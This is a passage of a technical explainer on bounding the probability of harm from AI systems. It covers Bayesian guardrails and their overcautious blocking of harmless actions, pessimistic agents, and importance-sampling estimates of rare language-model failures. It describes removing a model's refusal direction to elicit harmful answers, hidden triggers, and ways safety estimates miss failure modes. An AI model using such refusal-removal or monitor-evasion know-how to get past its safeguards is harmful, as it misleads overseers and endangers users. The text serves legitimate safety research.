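| Icy floor | 0.0001 | 0.60 |

A cutoff just under 0.0005 excludes the icy-floor hypothesis. The strong bound is then 0.02, so a limit of 0.03 allows the stride. The weak bound is 1.8. The posterior-weighted average prediction is 0.002, but it isn't an upper bound because the probability of harm is higher if the floor is damp, which it may be. If the icy-floor hypothesis still had a posterior of 0.001, the strong bound would be 0.60 and the robot could not take the stride.

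Both propositions hold for all actions at once, so they remain valid even when an agent searches for actions with a low estimated probability of harm. A safety critic that is accurate only on average lacks this guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data from a fixed distribution, which needs neither δ nor the true theory's prior probability. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. But the proof does not establish how much data is enough, and a learning robot's data are not independent.

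### When the guardrail blocks everything

Suppose a false theory matches the true one except that it gives each long stride a 50% chance of a fall. Until somebody takes a long stride, both theories predict the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change. If the false theory started with a hundredth of the true theory's prior, its posterior remains a hundredth of the true theory's, and it stays in the set. The guardrail therefore blocks every long stride, so the robot can't collect the evidence that would refute the theory. With a cutoff just under 0.0005, a prior of about 5 in a million would be enough to block long strides forever.

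Evidence from another source can end the deadlock. If a person guides the robot through five long strides without a fall, the alarmist theory's posterior drops below 1/2,000 of the true theory's, and the guardrail discards it. Theories that differ only slightly about the danger take much longer to tell apart. If the true chance of a fall is 0.02 and the chance under the rival theory is 0.04, discarding the rival takes about 470 strides and nine falls on average.

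The bound is most useful when dangerous theories also make distinctive predictions about safe actions. Suppose a theory of a slippery floor predicts that the foot slips in 10% of short steps, while the true rate is 1%. Starting from the same 1-to-100 ratio, about 42 short steps are enough on average to discard the theory without risking a long stride.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. They note that some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest addressing this with a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

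### The assumptions

The guarantee assumes that the true theory is in the set. If it is missing, more data can increase confidence in a wrong bound. For example, a long stride might cause a fall with probability 0.003, while the only two theories put it at 0.001 and 0.01. The first fits better, so its posterior approaches 1. With equal priors, the second theory's posterior falls below a cutoff of 0.0005 after about 3,600 strides on average. The bound is then 0.001, a third of the true probability. The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only theories are that it is biased toward heads or equally biased toward tails. The posterior swings between the two theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

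The propositions also require a countable set of theories with a positive prior on the true one. If friction can take any value in a continuous range, a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero. A grid of values avoids the zero but probably leaves out the true value. (Gaussian-process confidence sets handle continuous functions directly, at the price of an assumed bound on their complexity.)

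**The engineer knows a lower limit on the true theory's prior.** The cutoff depends on P(i\*), although nobody knows which theory is i\*. In a rich set of theories, this prior is tiny. If a theory's prior halves with every bit needed to describe it, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the cutoff must be below 4 × 10⁻³². Evidence can still push rivals below such a low cutoff, because its effect multiplies across trials. A rival that predicts a 50% chance of a fall drops out after 105 harmless trials, even if its prior equals the true theory's. But a rival never drops out if no safe data bear on it.

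Each theory has its own definition of harm, and the bound applies to harm as the true theory defines it. One theory might count every fall, while another counts only falls that the robot's sensor records. As long as the sensor works, no data can distinguish the two. If it fails, the theory about recorded falls fits the data better, because the data contain only what the sensor recorded. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough cutoff, both theories probably stay in the set until the sensor first fails. The guardrail could therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

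The probability of harm also depends on the time span. If the guardrail limits the chance of a fall at the next step, the risks from each step still add up over an episode.

The program can compute the posterior and search the set of remaining theories. A cutoff of 0.0005 can leave up to 2,000 theories to check for each proposed action.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game where these assumptions hold almost perfectly. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the action's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory with the same prior, so the program can calculate the posterior exactly.

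If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best action, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. The guardrail removes any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a limit C, and the episode also ends if no actions are left.

They ran 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails:

- One that knew the true theory had almost no explosions when C was small, but many at C = 0.1. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion.
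- One that used the posterior average had no explosions at small C. At larger C it exploded often and generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
- The guardrail from Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on the cutoff. With α close to 0 it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1 it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

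With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proposition gives 95% confidence only when α is below 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee when α is above about 0.001. The guarantee is therefore available only at the cautious end of the range of α. The posterior was exact, so approximation cannot explain the lost reward.

A second experiment measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. At larger cutoffs, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low at those cutoffs. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, for which an underestimate matters less.

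### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The committee argument has a predecessor that doesn't require a definition of harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that selects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability reaches β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. The agent can also defer to a mentor. It tends to do so when the mentor's policy might earn much more than that worst-case value, and always does so when the value is zero.

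Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w)

Here w is the prior on the true world model, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The proof uses a model identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Until E happens, both models fit the data equally well, so this model's posterior stays at c_E times the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent includes this model among those it considers, and any plan that leads straight to E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

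This approach gets its safety from the same kind of alarmist theory that makes the guardrail too restrictive. It protects against catastrophes that nobody thought to specify, but it does not distinguish them from harmless novelties. For example, the agent may leave the first long stride to the mentor because that is also unprecedented.

The required pessimism is extreme. If w = 0.01 and c_E = 0.01, a 95% guarantee needs β = 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the posterior on the true model, and that this posterior would then serve as the prior. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero, but they don't show how quickly either happens. All these results assume that the agent's set of models contains the true world. They offer no tractable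 algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

### Replacing the posterior with a neural network

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a neural network to output the posterior average directly, because nobody can enumerate all theories of a complicated world. Bengio warns in the blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that standard training methods can settle on one hypothesis when others fit the data equally well.

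The posterior average supports only a weak bound. The true theory contributes at least δ · P(i\*) times the true harm probability to the average, except with probability δ. If the network's estimate Q is at most e too low, then

P(harm | i\*) ≤ (Q + e) / (δ · P(i\*))

In the running example, this is 2,000 · (Q + e). Certifying a limit of 0.03 requires Q + e to be at most 0.000015, so the network's error must be below 15 in a million for every action the agent might propose.

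The strong bound can still hold when posteriors are approximated, provided the errors are relative. If every estimated posterior is within a factor of 10 of the exact one, lowering the cutoff from 0.0005 to 0.00005 keeps the true theory in the set, though it also keeps more rival theories that assign a high probability to harm. But if each estimate is only guaranteed to be within 0.001 of the exact value, which would be excellent accuracy for most purposes, the true theory's estimated posterior may be zero, and no positive cutoff is guaranteed to keep it.

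Sampling theories instead of listing them has a similar drawback, because finding an improbable theory can take thousands of draws. A theory with a posterior of 0.0005 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 6,000 draws. If the program draws a new sample for each of 500 decisions, it needs about 18,400 draws per decision for a 95% chance that the theory appears in every sample. The bound also needs a separate margin for errors in each theory's harm prediction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior, and they leave the correction for a learned estimator's errors as an open problem.

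*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the neural approach further, describing a network trained to approximate the posterior and a guardrail that withholds an output if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. Proposition 4.5 does not apply to this guardrail because it uses the network's own harm estimate, not that of the worst plausible theory.

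They still require the set of models to include a correct one, and they measure safety by the posterior rather than the true probability of harm. They assume without proof that enough training makes the network's error small on nearly all the questions it is given in use. They recommend a safety margin for the remaining error, but acknowledge that a network with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve could make those questions common.

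Their main theorem addresses a different risk, that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine to cause a disaster. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers: how likely such predictors are before training, and how much training favours them. Neither can be computed directly in practice. The argument that the product is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, though a single such mistake can make a robot fall.

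LawZero, the research organisation behind this work, intends the predictor to check other AI systems' actions and block harmful ones. In November 2026, none of the papers on LawZero's research page reported an experimental test of a learned harm estimator.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested how well language models carry out Bayesian inference. On a simple problem, a model answering without step-by-step reasoning identified the most probable hypothesis but gave the hypotheses the wrong probabilities. With reasoning, it calculated the posterior exactly. On a harder problem, another model oversimplified the calculation when it could only reason, but came close to the ideal answer when it could also write and run code. A harm bound requires accurate probabilities, not just the most probable hypothesis, because it depends on whether a dangerous theory has a posterior of 0.001 or 0.0001.

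## Using a learned failure predictor to steer testing

A safety critic's estimate enters the bound directly, so errors in the critic carry over to the bound. Steered testing instead uses a learned failure predictor only to choose which cases to run. The predictor estimates how likely a frozen policy is to fail from a given start. After running these cases, the engineer estimates the failure probability from their outcomes, reweighted to correct for the uneven selection.

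### Reweighting the outcomes

Let p(x) be the probability that an episode starts in condition x in ordinary use, and f\*(x) the true chance that the policy fails from there. The failure probability is

V = Σ p(x) · f\*(x)

Now suppose the engineer draws the starts from another distribution, q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

V = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f\*(x)

This estimate is the average of w(x) · C over the engineer's tests, where C is 1 if the test ended in failure and 0 if not, and the weight w(x) is p(x)/q(x). This is importance sampling. The arithmetic is the same as for reweighting old episodes to evaluate a new policy, but here the policy stays fixed and only the distribution of starts changes.

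The predictor affects the estimate only through q. Even a bad predictor therefore leaves the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, as long as q(x) is above zero for every start that can occur and lead to failure. If q(x) is zero for such a start, the engineer never tests it, and the estimate omits its failures no matter how many tests the engineer runs.

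A bad predictor does raise the variance. For a single test, the variance is

Σ p(x)² · f\*(x)/q(x) − V²

which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f\*(x). A start that is 100 times as dangerous as another, and equally common, should therefore get ten times as many tests.

### A failure rate of 1 in 100,000

Suppose the robot starts one episode in 1,000 in an awkward crouch and falls in 1% of those episodes, but never falls from any other start. Its failure probability per episode is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. To estimate this with a relative standard error of 20%, the engineer needs about 25 falls, which takes about 2.5 million ordinary episodes.

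A predictor that recognises the crouch lets the engineer reach the same precision with 500 times fewer tests. The engineer draws half of the tests from ordinary use and starts the other half in the crouch. Crouches are then about 500 times as common as usual, so each has a weight of 0.002. In 5,000 tests the robot falls about 25 times, and the estimate is 25 × 0.002 / 5,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. The standard error is also 20%.

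If the predictor instead picks out a harmless pose, half of the tests are wasted. Falls occur only in the ordinary tests, where each fall has a weight of 2, and reaching the same precision takes 5 million episodes. If the engineer uses this predictor for 99% of the tests, each fall has a weight of 100 and the same precision takes 250 million episodes. The estimate is still correct on average in both cases.

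### When the predictor misses a failure mode

An estimate can be correct on average and still have a serious problem. Suppose that half of the risk comes from the crouch and half from a twisted hip, which the predictor rates as safe. Each pose starts one episode in 1,000 and leads to a fall 0.5% of the time, so the failure probability is still 1 in 100,000.

In 5,000 tests, half of them started in the crouch, the robot falls about 12 times from the crouch. Only two or three tests start with a twisted hip, and the chance that at least one of those ends in a fall is 1.2%. If none does, the estimate is about 1 in 200,000, half the true value. If one does, that fall alone adds 0.0004 to the estimate, 40 times the true failure probability. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions of the 5,000 tests, but the engineer runs them only once.

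The usual error bars don't show the problem, because the engineer calculates them from the same sample. With 12 or 13 falls, all with the same small weight, a standard 95% interval runs from about 2.2 to 7.8 in a million, which excludes the true value of 10 in a million. With ten times as many tests, the engineer would still have an 88% chance of missing the twisted hip, and the interval would be narrower.

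Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn of this kind of dangerous underestimate that no diagnostic detects. They propose a sampler with a certificate that allows accurate estimates of bounds on the failure probability. The sampler uses neural networks to learn the set of failing cases and relies on the set's dominating points, which are roughly the most likely failures in each part of the set.

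### What an upper bound needs

An upper confidence bound has to allow for failures that the predictor misses, and this requires a limit on the weights. If no weight exceeds w_max, a steered test fails with probability at least V/w_max. After n steered tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound therefore becomes

V ≤ w_max · (1 − ω^(1/n))

or about 3 · w_max/n at 95% confidence.

The simplest way to limit the weights is to reserve a share of the tests for ordinary random starts. If the share is one half, q(x) is at least half of p(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 2. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 then takes about 600,000 clean tests, twice as many as without steering. Only if the engineer could prove that the predictor has missed nothing, and that every failure starts from the crouch, would w_max be 0.002 and 600 clean tests be enough.

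When the known failure mode produces falls, the engineer can bound the two groups of starts separately. In the first example, with 25 falls from about 2,500 crouches, the crouch contributes at most 15 in a million to the failure probability. The 2,500 ordinary tests had no falls from other starts, so those starts contribute at most 1,500 in a million. Each bound uses 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with 95% confidence. Almost all of the total bound comes from starts that the predictor rates as safe, and only more ordinary tests can reduce that part.

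### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Learning a good predictor seems to require many failures, but a reliable agent rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained their predictor on failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it was weaker. The predictor's inputs were the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.

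A predictor trained on weaker versions of the agent is useful if those versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Weaker versions fail more often, so the predictor's estimates may be far too high for the final agent, but their scale doesn't matter because doubling every estimate doesn't change which starts rank as most dangerous or how the tests are distributed. The program draws an ordinary start, accepts it for testing with probability √f(x), where f is the predictor, and divides the outcome by √f(x). To correct for the overall scale, it multiplies the result by the average of √f over many starts, which it can estimate without running any episodes.

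Uesato and colleagues tested two simulated agents. One drove a car around random tracks, where hitting a wall was a failure, and the other kept a humanoid body standing. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. The table gives the number of episodes for two tasks:

| Task | Agent | Random tests | Steered tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
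| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure probability | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure probability | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time. The predictor saves much less testing in estimation than in search because a search ends at the first failure of any kind, while an estimate has to include every kind in the right proportion.

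The predictor also helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After up to 500,000 random tests, 36 versions had no recorded falls, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen using steered testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. The last version was not the safest, because reliability went up and down during training.

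Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator will often come out too low if the predictor underrates the danger of some starts. They suggest this may be uncommon because a predictor trained on weak agents usually overrates danger, and because the humanoid's predictor gives higher estimates for starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the steered ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when the random tests find no failures.

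The estimates matched reference values from long random tests, which supports the claim that the predictor missed little. For the humanoid, the random tests took 20 million episodes. An engineer who could run such a test for a new agent would not need steering. In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues state that adversarial testing makes weak assumptions but provides no guarantees.

### Rare outputs of language models

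A language model's rare failures may come from an unusual input or from an unlucky draw of words in the answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the first case. They estimated how often random inputs would make a particular token the top choice for the next token in three small models. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4 billion samples, ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

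The importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token. Activation extrapolation instead records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token, so it doesn't need an input that does. The better version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 samples into 4 billion synthetic ones.

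Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton give an example where it could not work: a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, so a search would give an estimate of zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model with a deliberately hidden trigger could pose a similar problem for any test that has to find a failure before counting it.

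In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Because of this bias, extrapolation beat their own more accurate method when they scored the methods with a penalty that falls mainly on underestimates. They describe the bias as a conservative hedge, but like a safety critic that is conservative on average, it gives no guarantee for any particular token.

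### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

The second source of failures is the randomness in how a model samples its answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

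To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they build an unsafe version of the model. They compare its internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version then counts with the weight

w = P(answer | original model) / P(answer | unsafe model)

For example, an answer with probability 10⁻⁹ under the original model and 10⁻⁶ under the unsafe one counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer.

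Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the answers less like the original model's, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues use two further settings to keep the steered model close to the original. One mixes the original model's probabilities into each choice of token, and the other can switch to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They run an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to choose one combination of settings for all the requests.

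With 1,000 steered samples per request, most estimates were close to the reference values from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across the tests, the method matched such reference values with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating how often a model makes up facts or agrees excessively with the user, and it helped most when these failures were rare.

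The references are too coarse to check the smallest estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose reference was zero. A request with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out this way, and if it stays in, its reference is at least 1 in 10,000. They list an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, but 10,000 ordinary samples with no harmful answers would show only that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000.

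Mixing in the original model token by token satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate but hardly limits the weights. If the original model supplies half of the probability at each token, the weight can double with every token and reach about a million after 20. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole answer would keep every weight at or below 2. This would make an upper bound possible, though the bound would again take more samples than ordinary testing.

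An estimate for one request is also a poor guide to the probability for a slightly different wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, and these changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. The request estimated at 5 × 10⁻¹² had a paraphrase estimated at 0.0015. The automatic judge that decides which answers count as harmful is another source of error.

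In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to rarer events by training a copy of the model until the event becomes common. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. In one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. For GPT-2, a small model, each estimate used 128 samples, and for a typical event 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. During training, the program monitors the unevenness of the importance weights, which correct for sampling from the copy instead of the original model. This catches instability in the weights it has observed, but it cannot detect a kind of failure that the copy never produces.

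*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. At several points during generation, the method groups partial answers by how promising they look according to the model's internal signals. It copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones. A partial answer with a weight of 0.001 might become ten copies with a weight of 0.0001 each, so the total weight stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of signal and that a better signal reduces the variance.

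### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may test 1,000 queries before release, while users will send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest failure probabilities among the test queries to forecast the highest among the later queries. They measure the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behavior. Then they fit a straight line to the ten most dangerous queries, relating −ln(−ln p) to ln n, where 1 in n queries is that dangerous, and extend the line to larger n.

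Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method extrapolates by shrinking it by a third again for each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Lowering the second measurement about threefold, to 10⁻⁴·⁵, would lower the last forecast almost sixfold, to 0.3%.

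Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and this average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

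The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test queries, was too low 72% of the time. Both rates are far above the 5% that a 95% upper bound allows.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the program can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. In cases where no test query reached a probability of 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. The forecasts have no uncertainty ranges. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would be false if attackers adapted to the model.

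Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates as input for such forecasts. They tested 30% of their paraphrased requests, and the results predicted the worst cases in the remaining 70% well. Combining the estimates with a forecast still requires an unbiased estimate for each query and an assumption about untested queries.

### Estimates, extrapolations and bounds

These studies report three kinds of result. An unbiased estimate is correct on average but can be too low nearly every time, as in the twisted hip example. An extrapolation is correct if the fitted pattern continues beyond the data. An upper bound is false with probability at most ω if its stated conditions hold.

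| Study | What it delivers | Main way it can come out too low |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Unbiased estimate | The final agent fails in ways that weaker ones did not |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Unbiased estimate | The search finds no input that triggers the output |
| Wu and Hilton, activation extrapolation | Extrapolation | The parts of the activations are not independent |
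| Angell and colleagues | Unbiased estimate for each query | The unsafe model rarely gives some of the original's harmful answers |
| Yang and colleagues | Unbiased estimate for each query | The altered copy misses some forms of the event |
| Liu and colleagues | Unbiased estimate for each query | No sampled answer reaches the event |
| Jones and colleagues | Extrapolation to more queries | The trend changes, or the queries do |
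| Arief and colleagues | Estimated bound with a certificate | The conditions for the certificate do not hold |

After a training update, the engineer can keep using the old failure predictor, because an outdated predictor affects only the variance of the estimate. The new policy still needs its own tests.
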